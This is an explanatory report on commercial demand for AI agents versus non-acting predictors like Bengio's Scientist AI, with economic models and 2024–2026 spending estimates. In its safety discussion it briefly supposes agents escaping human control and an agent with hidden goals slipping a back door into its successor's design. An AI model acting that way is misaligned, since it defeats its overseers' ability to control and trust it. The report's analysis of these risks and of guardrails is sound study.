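# Commercial demand for autonomous AI agents and for question-answering systems

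## What separates a predictor, a chatbot and an agent

Companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems that answer questions and others, called agents, that carry out work. The leading developers now put much of their effort into agents. Some AI safety researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, think that sufficiently powerful agents could escape human control, and they propose building a system that explains and predicts but does not act. How much money such a system could make, and how much good it could do, depends on what it lacks compared with existing products.

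When an online shop's card payments start failing on a Friday evening, an engineer might give the error logs to a predictor, a system that returns explanations and probabilities for statements but takes no action. It could return a 70% probability that a security certificate on the connection to the bank has expired, 20% that the afternoon's software update introduced a fault, and 10% that the card network is overloaded, with the evidence for each. If the predictor is calibrated, statements it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true about 70% of the time. The engineer still has to pick a cause, fix it and check whether payments work again.

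A chatbot answers questions and drafts text when asked, and a person decides what to do with the output. Given the same logs, it might identify the certificate as the likely cause, write the commands to renew it and draft an apology to customers. The engineer reads the commands, perhaps corrects one, and runs them.

An agent pursues a task over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human input. Here the engineer tells the agent only that payments need to work again. It renews the certificate and sends a test payment. The test fails, so the agent reads the new error, undoes the afternoon's update, tests again and reports that payments are clearing.

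The chatbot and the agent may well contain the same language model. A language model only produces text. Ordinary software called a scaffold turns that text into actions by calling the model repeatedly, carrying out its outputs and feeding the results back. So the difference between the two products lies partly in the software around the model and what that software has permission to do.

### Autonomy comes in degrees

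Sellers do not use the word "agent" this strictly. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition in research or industry. In their definitions, OpenAI emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic emphasizes a model that directs its own process and tool use. The label can apply to a program that calls one tool, one that works through a long task alone, or one that adapts its behaviour over time.

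*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a finer scale, which ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In the payment case, an engineer who is the operator runs the investigation and asks the agent for help with single steps, such as summarising a log. A collaborator splits the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant lets the agent plan and execute, and supplies preferences and missing information along the way. An approver might only sign off the risky steps, and an observer watches. The model and its tools can stay the same across all five levels. The paper treats autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy.

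Feng and colleagues put "copilot" products, which stay in the background until the user calls on them, at the lowest of their levels of autonomy. These products are hard to tell apart from chatbots, so the sales a company reports under "agents" can include a good deal of spending on systems that mostly answer questions.

Autonomy is only part of what worries Bengio, Cohen and colleagues. Their 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, breaks agency into three ingredients, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A weather model has no preference about the weather, a comparison that came up in a 2026 interview with Bengio by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Bengio and colleagues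 hold that dangerous agency needs all three ingredients. They plan to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the affordances to a single kind of output, a probability.

### The Scientist AI proposal

They call the planned system Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories that could explain a body of data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The approach is Bayesian: the system keeps many theories at once and weights each by how simple it is and how well it accounts for the data, without committing to a single winner. If *D* is the data, *T* a theory, *X* a question with its context and *Y* a possible answer, the inference machine approximates

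$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

The probability of an answer is found by multiplying its probability under each theory by the weight of that theory, then adding the results. Suppose the engineer asks whether payments will clear within ten minutes of renewing the certificate. Suppose also that the chance is 95% if the certificate is the cause, 5% if the software update is the cause, and 20% if the card network is overloaded, since an overload may pass by itself. With the weights given earlier, the answer is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.20, or about 70%. A real system could not list every theory, so a neural network would estimate the sum.

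Much of the design concerns what counts as data. Current language models learn to imitate what people write, and then to produce answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training data that distinguishes "someone claimed this" from "this is true". If a colleague wrote that the certificate is fine, the data would record as fact only that the colleague wrote it. Whether the certificate is fine would remain a hypothesis, and the system would have to explain why the colleague wrote the message, perhaps because they checked the wrong server. The paper sets out requirements for separating claims from facts but leaves the algorithm for later work.

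Scientist AI also keeps no memory between queries, and the same query with the same context gives the same result. If the engineer tries the certificate and it fails, the next question has to include that fact. Bengio and colleagues chose this design because a system could use a lasting internal state to store a goal and track its own situation. They also point out that feeding the outputs and new observations back into the next query starts to turn the predictor into an agent.

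A prediction can still affect events through the people who read it. A published forecast that a payment network will collapse might drive merchants away and help cause the collapse. One remedy in the 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That protects against self-fulfilling forecasts, but a paying customer will often want to know what happens if they act on the answer, and that question needs different wording.

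Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI. First, it would help researchers by generating hypotheses and suggesting informative experiments for people to run. LawZero (2025), the non-profit Bengio founded to build the system, named drug discovery as one field that could benefit. Second, it would act as a guardrail, estimating the risk of an agent's proposed action and blocking the action if the risk is too high. If the payment agent had proposed restoring a database from backup, for example, the guardrail might have estimated an 8% chance of losing the last hour's orders and blocked the action because the shop's limit was 1%. Third, it would help people build safer AI, including superintelligent AI, which surpasses human intellect. They argue that it would be more trustworthy than an agent for this work, because an agent with hidden goals could slip a back door into its successor's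 design, while a system without goals would have no reason to.

Sales of guardrails would probably rise with sales of agents, because a guardrail needs an agent to guard. Research tools would more often compete for budgets with agents that also run the analysis.

LawZero has no product yet, so there are no sales figures to show how buyers would respond. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail. Its money so far comes from philanthropists, who gave about $40 million when it started in June 2025, and from governments, with Canada and Germany announcing up to C$300 million more in September 2026, according to LawZero (2026). The safety case is also narrower than a customer might assume. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*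 (2026) explains that it addresses hidden goals inside the predictor, under stated assumptions. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes, such as a wrong forecast that leads a shop to renew the wrong certificate.

### The dispute over demand

The case for building a predictor goes beyond safety. Bengio and colleagues write that Scientist AI might deliver the benefits of AI "in areas that matter most to society", and they single out healthcare as a high-reward area. On this view, progress in those areas depends on understanding which theory of a disease is right, which molecule is worth testing and which policy is likely to backfire. A system can form hypotheses and design experiments without having goals of its own, and people can carry out the experiments. Critics sometimes overlook the limits of this claim. Bengio and colleagues say "might", and they grant that many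 of the tasks humans perform require agency, so they are not promising a predictor that could do a payment engineer's job.

Robert Wiblin, introducing the 80,000 Hours interview, summarized the commercial objection: "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one." He called this the biggest practical objection "until recently", because Bengio has now extended the design so that the predictor can serve as the core of an agent. Bengio agreed that the world is demanding and building agents with goals, and told Wiblin that he could have explained better how his predictor fits into such a world. A year earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he had said that agents were where companies "can make the fast buck". *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reports that remark and his view that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible".

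Taken literally, the two positions could both be true. The uses of AI that matter most to society might need only good predictions, even if customers spend most of their money on systems that process invoices and write software. The disagreement matters for funding, because a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would, by Wiblin's summary, take billions of dollars from companies, governments or philanthropists. Companies have a reason to build one if customers will pay for predictions. Otherwise, its social benefits have to attract much more public or charitable money than LawZero has raised so far.

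### Why revenue is an imperfect guide

The value a product creates is its whole benefit, whoever receives it. Value capture is the part of that benefit that buyers pay the seller as revenue, and it can be a small fraction of the whole. Suppose the failed payments cost the shop $50,000 an hour, and a predictor's diagnosis ends the failure two hours sooner. The diagnosis is worth $100,000, so a seller who charges $20 for it captures 0.02% of the value. Now suppose an agent ends the failure at the same moment, and its seller charges $2,000 because the agent also saves the shop an evening of an engineer's time. The agent earns a hundred times the predictor's revenue, although the only additional benefit is that evening's work.

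The example was chosen to favor the predictor, and a different one could favor the agent. A diagnosis may be worth nothing until morning if no engineer is awake to use it. A company may also pay for an agent all year and get little done with it, in which case revenue overstates value. Even so, low revenue for predictors and high revenue for agents do not by themselves refute Bengio's claim about social benefit or show that agents do the most good.

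Chatbot revenue does not by itself show that a market for predictors exists. People pay heavily for chatbots that answer and do not act, but those chatbots do much more than estimate what is true. They draft letters, write code and argue for whatever the user wants. Someone who asks for a complaint to an airline wants it to be persuasive, and a 62% probability that the airline owes compensation is at best one input. Scientist AI, as Goldman describes the plan, would not try to persuade, flatter or please, though chatbot subscribers may be paying partly to be pleased.

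So chatbot revenue is neither an estimate of demand for probabilities nor a reliable upper limit on it. An insurer or hospital that distrusts a chatbot's confident prose might pay well for a probability that proves reliable. Markets where buyers already pay for predictions themselves provide better evidence.

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a yearly figure, usually by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. A company that took in $100 million in December has a run rate of $1.2 billion, but if its monthly revenue had been growing by 10% a month, it received about $750 million over the year. Comparing one fast-growing AI company's run rate with another's annual revenue can therefore show a large difference even when their sales are the same.

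API access is paid access to a model through an application programming interface, which lets one program call another. It is usually billed by the amount of text processed, which is poor evidence of what the text was for. A bank's software asking for one risk estimate and a scaffold forty steps into repairing a payment system both generate API revenue, though the scaffold will usually run up the larger bill because it calls the model repeatedly.

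## The economic argument for agents and a model of its size

The debate over whether AI should give advice or take action is older than any of the products. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on how to give a superhuman AI goals that suit humanity. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he objected that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user, who can ask for a different route.

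In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given data *D*. The tool then describes *A* to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries *A* out. Programmers can replace the execution with a summary wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky thought nearly all software of the time allowed this. His tool would do a little more for its user than a predictor like Scientist AI. For the shop with the failed card payments, the tool would rank the possible repairs and recommend one, while the predictor would give only the chance that a given repair works. An engineer could get much the same ranking from the predictor by asking about each repair in turn.

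Some people told Karnofsky that a tool would have to start acting in order to gather data. He answered that it could explain what data it lacked and how to get them, and that its owners could automate individual steps of the collection once those steps had proved reliable. Others said that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that such people would also ignore safety theory, so security measures would be needed to stop them. That may be right about safety, but it does not answer the commercial objection. He expected tools to be "extraordinarily useful" but did not estimate what their users would give up by choosing them over agents.

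### Gwern on speed and error

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents will earn more than tools because they take slow and fallible people out of the work. He also argued that agents will become more intelligent than tools because they can choose their own data, computation and experiments.

The claim about earnings rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, then speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times faster. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so better software can at most double its speed. For the failed payments, suppose an engineer needs two hours to find the fault and one hour to fix it. An instant diagnosis would make the whole job three times faster, while an agent that diagnoses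 and repairs the fault in five minutes would make it 36 times faster.

The same arithmetic limits the gain from using agents when the slow step is not a person. If a committee spends two weeks considering a predictor's advice before a three-year drug trial, removing the committee saves only about 1% of the total time. Amdahl's law therefore predicts a large premium for agents in trading or software, where work can run at machine speed, and a small one where work waits on biology or construction. Finding out how often people are the slow step requires measuring particular tasks.

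Gwern adds that human involvement makes results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players consult chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions and still contributed a good deal. From about 2007, by his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a mouse slip. But few jobs have both a fixed goal and an undisputed result, as chess does. A player who always accepted the program's move would have avoided most of those losses, but would not have been checking the program's choices.

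Removing people also carries risks. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted faster than its staff could diagnose the problem. He still expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. He also points out that people want to reach their destination, and that directions are a poor substitute. But navigation apps found an enormous market years before anyone could hail a driverless car.

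### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern starts his argument about intelligence with a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better when acting helps. The proof doesn't show how large any advantage is or account for the cost of building the agent.

Gwern cites results from machine learning to show how large the advantage of agents can be. One result is that a system can learn from far fewer examples if it chooses them itself. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct answer switches from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of a thousand randomly chosen examples. If it can choose each example, it needs only ten, because it can ask about the midpoint, discard half the line and repeat. His best-known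 case is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of human players, and Gwern credits its later games against itself with raising it from professional to superhuman strength.

Most of his examples involve no action in the outside world. An attention mechanism chooses which parts of an input to focus on. Other methods choose how long to compute, which stored examples to study next or how many layers a network should have. A predictor could use all of these and still output only probabilities. AlphaGo's games against itself were also harmless, since they took place on a simulated board, but they trained the program on a reward for winning. Bengio and colleagues want to keep goals out of their system, so they would have to give up that kind of training, which may be the larger sacrifice.

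Physical experiments are different because somebody has to act to get the data. Karnofsky's answer still works here, since the system can propose an experiment and people can run it. But this adds delay, so Amdahl's law applies again. Waiting an afternoon for a scientist's approval barely slows a month-long cell culture, but waiting for approval of each trial would stall a search that needs a million quick ones. Gwern acknowledges that agent-style training is harder to build and can need much more computation.

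The computer scientist Boaz Barak has disputed the claim about intelligence but conceded much of the claim about earnings. He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting the next piece of text in a huge, fixed dataset, because a model cannot take trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that prediction took 99.9% of the computation behind models like GPT-3.5, with a small amount of further training to turn the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. That percentage is out of date, since developers now use far more computation for training by trial and reward. A final step that uses little computation can also add a lot of ability. But if Barak is even roughly right, a developer that chooses not to build agents keeps most of the intelligence. He did not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits, and his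 vision of useful AI includes systems that drive, write code and execute trades.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, has made the case for tools to a wider public. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) covers his talk at a technology conference in Lisbon that November, where he said tools could bring an inspiring future without artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any task better than people. He called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". To counter the market pressure to build it, he wants companies to have to show that an AI system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines do, so that nobody could profit from an uncontrollable one. Tegmark defines a tool as AI that people can control, which could include an AI system that acts. A predictor might therefore not deliver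 all the benefits he expects from tools.

### The RAND model

None of these writers measured the gap. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, tried to, for the research organization RAND. He modeled two versions of an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only ever assists people. In Agent World, each AI agent works at least as well as a person, and firms can create more agents by buying computers. Output in Tool World is

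$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,(A\,L_H)^{1-\alpha}$$

and in Agent World it is

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,\big(A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big)^{1-\alpha}$$

*Y* is output, or GDP. *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, and *L_H* is the number of human workers. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which Sytsma sets at 0.35. *L_AI* is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers whose output one agent matches, which ranges from 1 to 10. If an economy with 100 million workers adds 100 million agents and ω is 1, effective labor doubles. With capital and technology unchanged, output is multiplied by 2^0.65, a rise of about 57%. If ω is 10, output rises almost fivefold.

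The number of agents depends on computing hardware:

$$L_{AI} = \chi K_C$$

*K_C* is the stock of hardware and χ is the number of full-time agents that one unit of it can run. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on hardware, whose price falls by 15% a year. After a "takeoff" year somewhere between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper. By 2045 a dollar would buy about 26 times as much hardware as in 2025. At the top of Sytsma's range, each unit would also run about 26 times as many agents, so a dollar's worth of hardware would run more than 600 times as many as in 2025. More agents produce more output, some of which pays for hardware to run still more agents, a feedback loop that Tool World lacks.

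Technology improves through research:

$$\dot{A} = \lambda R^{\beta} A^{\phi}$$

Here *Ȧ* is the rate at which technology advances, and *R* is research effort, counted in human researchers. Sytsma chooses λ so that productivity initially grows by about 0.9% a year, and sets β at 1, so that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of advance. The exponent φ is the effect of existing knowledge on finding new ideas. He sets it at 0.45 and explains that a positive value makes ideas harder to find, but in the equation as printed, a positive value makes them easier to find. His explanation fits an equation for the growth rate, *Ȧ*/*A* = λ*R*^β*A*^(−φ). The difference is small at his baseline. When technology doubles, the growth rate that a given number of researchers can sustain falls by 32% under the printed equation and by 27% under the growth-rate equation.

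AI enters this equation through *R*. In Tool World, AI assistance makes each human researcher count as 1.1 to 1.9 researchers. In Agent World, AI researchers join the workforce, each counting as 1 to 20 human researchers, and their number can keep growing.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges.

| Economy | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
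|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agents add 3.8 percentage points of yearly growth on average, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 Agent World's GDP is about 3.6 times Tool World's, though Sytsma puts the multiple at "nearly four" in the preface, three in the summary and 3.55 in the results.

A few extreme simulations pull the average up. At the two median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.65 times as large as Tool World after 20 years. Sytsma reports that in some runs the gap reaches several orders of magnitude, and a single run that ended 1,000 times larger would alone add 1 to the average multiple. The gap depends most on χ, the number of agents per unit of hardware. Sytsma has no direct evidence for χ and tries values a thousandfold apart.

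Tool World does better than Agent World in about 2% of simulations, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. This happens when agents are inefficient and hardware is scarce. Another reason may be that human researchers get a boost from AI assistants in Tool World, but the research equation for Agent World leaves that boost out.

Sytsma also asked how much Tool World's safety would have to be worth for a planner to choose it anyway. He added up each simulation's output to 2045, discounting the future at 8% a year, and gave very rich outcomes less weight for planners who dislike risk more. A highly cautious planner would need safety benefits worth a total of 1.2 times 2025 GDP over the whole period, and one with little aversion to risk would need 2.8 times. He calls this threshold relatively modest, since preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more. If the difference in growth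 persisted after 2045, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

### How far the assumptions produce the result

Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising", because he built Tool World so that the human population limits its growth. He assumes the population grows by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045, while the supply of agents grows with investment. The simulations therefore cannot test whether human labor is the bottleneck.

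His Tool World equation also severely limits what tools can contribute, because AI affects the economy only through *A*, the technology that researchers produce. A chatbot that helps a lawyer draft contracts faster, or a predictor that saves the shop's engineer two hours, adds nothing to output unless it also speeds up research. This largely explains why tools add only 3% to GDP over 20 years in the model. Even in research, the best assistant in the model less than doubles a scientist's productivity.

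*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models larger gains from tools than Sytsma does. It treats scientific productivity as the product of productivity at four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. If a tool makes scientists ten times as productive at design and the other stages don't slow down, science as a whole becomes ten times as productive and knowledge grows permanently faster. People still supply the judgment throughout. The paper does not compare tools with agents, but its model shows that Tool World's slow growth results from Sytsma's modelling choices rather than from leaving decisions to people.

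The model's assumptions favor agents. Sytsma sets ω to at least 1, although he accepts that existing systems may be less productive than the average worker. Firms might be able to offset a low ω by running more agents, but a low ω would matter a great deal if people had to check the agents' work, because human time would then limit output again. The model also adds *L_H* and ω*L_AI* together, which makes people and agents perfect substitutes, so the economy could in principle run without human workers. Sytsma notes that studies of current AI suggest people and AI complement each other, in which case Agent World would probably grow much more slowly. Finally, he assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want, which Bengio doubts.

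The most serious problem with applying this comparison to Scientist AI is that the two worlds differ in intelligence as well as autonomy. Tool World has narrow, specialized systems, while Agent World has AI that matches or beats people in every area. Neither world has a generally intelligent system without goals, so the 3.6-fold gap doesn't estimate what society would lose by choosing a highly intelligent predictor. The gap also measures GDP, only some of which would go to the companies selling agents.

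*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) comes closer to the right comparison because it holds the AI's knowledge fixed and changes only its autonomy. In the model, people face problems of varying difficulty as they work. Those who know enough to solve a problem do so, and the rest can ask someone more knowledgeable, which takes up that person's time. An autonomous AI can do the work or give advice, while a non-autonomous one can only advise.

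In Ide and Talamàs's model, total output is strictly higher when AI can act autonomously than when it can only advise. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so some of it goes unused if AI is limited to advice. As with Gwern's proof, the result follows from removing an option, and Ide and Talamàs do not estimate the size of the loss. More surprisingly, the least knowledgeable workers do better with advice-only AI, which helps them with hard problems at almost no cost and doesn't compete for their jobs. The most knowledgeable workers do better with autonomous AI because it can also take over routine work for them. A country that restricted agents might therefore be poorer overall while some of its workers were better off.

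### When some tasks resist automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, drop the assumption in Sytsma's model that most favors agents. In their model, the economy's many tasks depend on one another, and output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. For example, a building site with unlimited free architects still needs electricians. Jones and Tonetti call these limiting tasks weak links.

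How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They estimate that automating all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would then raise output by 18%. With σ at 0.5 the gain is 50%, with σ at 0.75 output more than triples, and as σ approaches 1 the gain becomes infinite. Software, one of the first industries they expect AI to automate, makes up about 2% of GDP. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in software would raise output by less than 1%.

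They also let automation spread over time, in research as well as in ordinary production. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been with constant growth. At this pace, it makes almost no difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. This suggests that the cost of refusing to use agents could take much longer to appear than in Sytsma's simulations. It does not show that the cost would be small, because a society that refused to use agents would leave far more than 3% of tasks to people.

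If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones (2026) explains in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth takes off only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A predictor would leave a weak link in every job, because a person would still have to act on its answers.

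The main dispute is over how soon the others disappear. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of a talk by Jones sensible, but predicts that automation will come earlier than Jones allows and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On that forecast, giving up agents would cost a great deal within 15 years.

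## How spending and use divide between answers and actions, 2024–2026

No large AI company reports how much of its revenue comes from answering questions and how much from carrying out work. Often the company cannot tell, because API bills record how much text a model processed, not what the text was for. Subscriptions also cover both answers and actions. In 2026 OpenAI folded Codex, its coding agent, into the ChatGPT app, which now offers Chat, Work and Codex, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. If a subscriber asks forty questions in a month and has Codex fix one bug, there is no obvious way to divide the fee between them.

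Outside estimates depend heavily on what the estimator counts as AI spending. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) compares four figures for 2025 that range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. The largest, from the research firm Gartner, includes $298 billion of smartphones with AI features and only $14 billion of generative AI models. The smallest comes from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Despite some serious weaknesses, Menlo's work is the best place to start because it breaks the total down by kind of product.

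### Coding overtakes chatbots

Menlo Ventures (2026) estimated in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that by September 2026 businesses were spending $176.8 billion a year to use generative AI. Of that, $77.3 billion went to applications, meaning finished products rather than raw access to a model. Coding products took $34.0 billion, or 44% of application spending, and chatbots took $25.0 billion, or 32%.

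*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports, from the same data, that spending on coding grew 7.7-fold in a year and spending on chatbots threefold. Dividing 2026 spending by those factors gives about $4.4 billion for coding in 2025 and $8.3 billion for chatbots. Businesses therefore spent almost twice as much on chatbots as on coding in 2025, but about a third more on coding than on chatbots in 2026.

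Menlo's earlier work extends the series back to 2024. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) put spending on coding at $550 million in 2024. It also reported that spending on general-purpose assistants grew 5.3-fold to $8.4 billion in 2025, which implies about $1.6 billion in 2024. *Menlo Ventures Report* (BigDATAwire, 2025) gives Menlo's estimate of $3.5 billion for API access in late 2024.

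| Business spending, $ billion a year | 2024 | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding products | 0.55 | 4.4 | 34.0 |
| Chatbots and assistants | 1.6 | 8.3 | 25.0 |
| API access to models | 3.5 | 12.5 | about 88 |
| All spending on using AI | 8.5 | 33 | 176.8 |

The $88 billion is a derived figure, explained below. Tully and colleagues originally published a figure of $4.0 billion for coding in 2025, so Menlo seems to have revised its estimate or changed what the category covers.

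The 2026 column contains run rates, as THE Journal's *Enterprise AI Spending Outpaces Adoption Growth, Report Finds* (2026) points out, though SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) treats the total as the amount businesses will spend in 2026. If the run rate was $33 billion in September 2025 and grew steadily, businesses spent about $85 billion over the following twelve months, less than half of the $177 billion total. If the $33 billion is a total for all of 2025, Menlo's growth factors compare an annual total with a run rate and are somewhat too high.

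Menlo also has a financial interest in the result because it is an investor in Anthropic, whose Claude Code is the best-selling coding agent. Its method combines a survey of about 400 American executives with its own model of the market, which outsiders cannot check. Still, chatbots would remain ahead only if Menlo were overstating spending on coding by more than a quarter.

Another venture capital firm, a16z, estimated a much larger share of spending for OpenAI than Menlo does. Its January 2026 survey of 100 large companies, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, put that share at about 56%. The survey found OpenAI ahead in general-purpose chatbots and Anthropic ahead in software development, so if Menlo overstates Anthropic's share, it probably overstates coding's share too.

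### The other $99.5 billion

Applications make up less than half of Menlo's 2026 total. The other $99.5 billion is probably API access plus infrastructure, such as databases that feed documents to a model. Menlo originally put 2025 spending at $37 billion, made up of $19 billion for applications, $12.5 billion for API access, $4.0 billion for training models and $1.5 billion for infrastructure. Its 2026 report gives $33 billion for 2025, which is the old total without training.

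The split between API access and infrastructure can be estimated from Menlo's figures. Menlo credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with $122.7 billion of business spending. Claude Code and Codex account for $24.0 billion of it. Menlo puts assistants from other companies at $9.5 billion, so the three developers' own chatbots should account for the remaining $15.5 billion of the chatbot category. That leaves about $83 billion for API access. Since the three developers have 95% of the API market, the whole market comes to about $88 billion, which leaves about $12 billion for infrastructure.

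Menlo may count some of this money twice. A customer pays the coding company Cursor, and Cursor pays Anthropic for the model behind its product. If Menlo counts both payments, part of the customer's money appears in both the coding and API access categories. Dubach found a similar overlap between AI developers and the cloud companies that resell their models, and subtracted about $18 billion from their combined reported run rates to correct for it.

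### Where the categories mislead

It is tempting to read coding as agents and chatbots as answers. Both readings are partly wrong.

In 2025 code completion brought in $2.3 billion of the original $4.0 billion in coding revenue, more than half. Completion software suggests the next few lines of code, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. Claude Code and Codex have since outgrown it. But if completion grew as fast as the independent coding companies, whose sales rose 2.9-fold, it would now bring in $6.7 billion, a fifth of the category. Programmers also ask coding agents to explain unfamiliar code, which is question answering.

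The category described in 2026 as chatbots has the opposite problem, in that it seems to have included agent platforms already. Menlo's 2025 figure for general-purpose assistants was $8.4 billion, including $750 million for agent platforms such as Salesforce's Agentforce. That total nearly matches the $8.3 billion that Menlo's growth factor implies for chatbots in the same year. A Chinese newspaper article on Menlo's findings, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), describes the category as chatbots and productivity assistants.

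Chatbots now carry out tasks as well as answer questions. ChatGPT's Work mode handles long, multi-step tasks, and Anthropic's Cowork lets a user give it access to files and a web browser. Menlo attributes the size of both categories to agents working best there, so it does not regard chatbots as products that only answer.

The remaining $18.3 billion of application spending is a mixture of chatbots and agents. Customer service products, led by the agent companies Sierra and Decagon, grew 4.3-fold to $2.7 billion, while marketing products grew only 1.8-fold, to $1.2 billion. Healthcare accounts for $3.7 billion, not counting the large developers' own products. Its biggest item in 2025 was software that drafts a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, which is effectively chatbot work because the doctor reads and signs the notes. In law, Menlo reports that Harvey and Legora have rebuilt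 their contract review products around agents.

API revenue is the hardest to classify. Tully and colleagues provide the best baseline. They found in November 2025 that only 16% of AI systems deployed by large businesses, and 27% of those deployed by startups, were true agents, in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adapts. Most of the other systems followed a fixed sequence of steps around a single call to a model. For example, an insurer's software might query a model about which department should handle each incoming claim, then forward the claim there. The model only answers a question, even though the software acts without human help.

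### A low and a high estimate

Because of these problems, the split can only be estimated as a range. The low estimate includes only the large developers' coding agents among applications, and uses the 16% figure from 2025 for spending outside applications. The high estimate includes all coding, all the smaller categories and half of chatbot spending. For spending outside applications, it uses 80%, which is agents' share of text on one large marketplace for models.

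| $ billion a year, September 2026 | Total | Agents, low | Agents, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code and Codex | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| Other coding products | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Chatbots | 25.0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Other applications | 18.3 | 0 | 18.3 |
| API access and infrastructure | 99.5 | 15.9 | 79.6 |
| All | 176.8 | 39.9 (23%) | 144.4 (82%) |

Within applications, agents' share of spending ranges from 31% to 84%. Counting half of chatbot spending as agent spending is a guess, but counting none or all of it would move the high estimate by only seven percentage points. API access matters much more because it accounts for most of the gap between the two totals. If all coding applications count as agents and no other applications do, agents receive more than half of business spending once they account for 55% of spending outside applications.

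Agents probably account for more than 16% of spending, because that figure counted deployed systems, and an agent usually costs more to run than a system that calls a model once. The figure also dates from the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Menlo credits with making long tasks practical. But nobody has published a breakdown of API revenue that would show the actual share.

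The shift toward agents is clearer than their exact share of spending. Claude Code and Codex earned about $1 billion of the $19 billion that businesses spent on applications in 2025, or 5%. By September 2026 their share had risen to 31%. Chatbot revenue tripled over the same period, so agents grew rapidly without the market for answers shrinking.

### Checking against the companies' own figures

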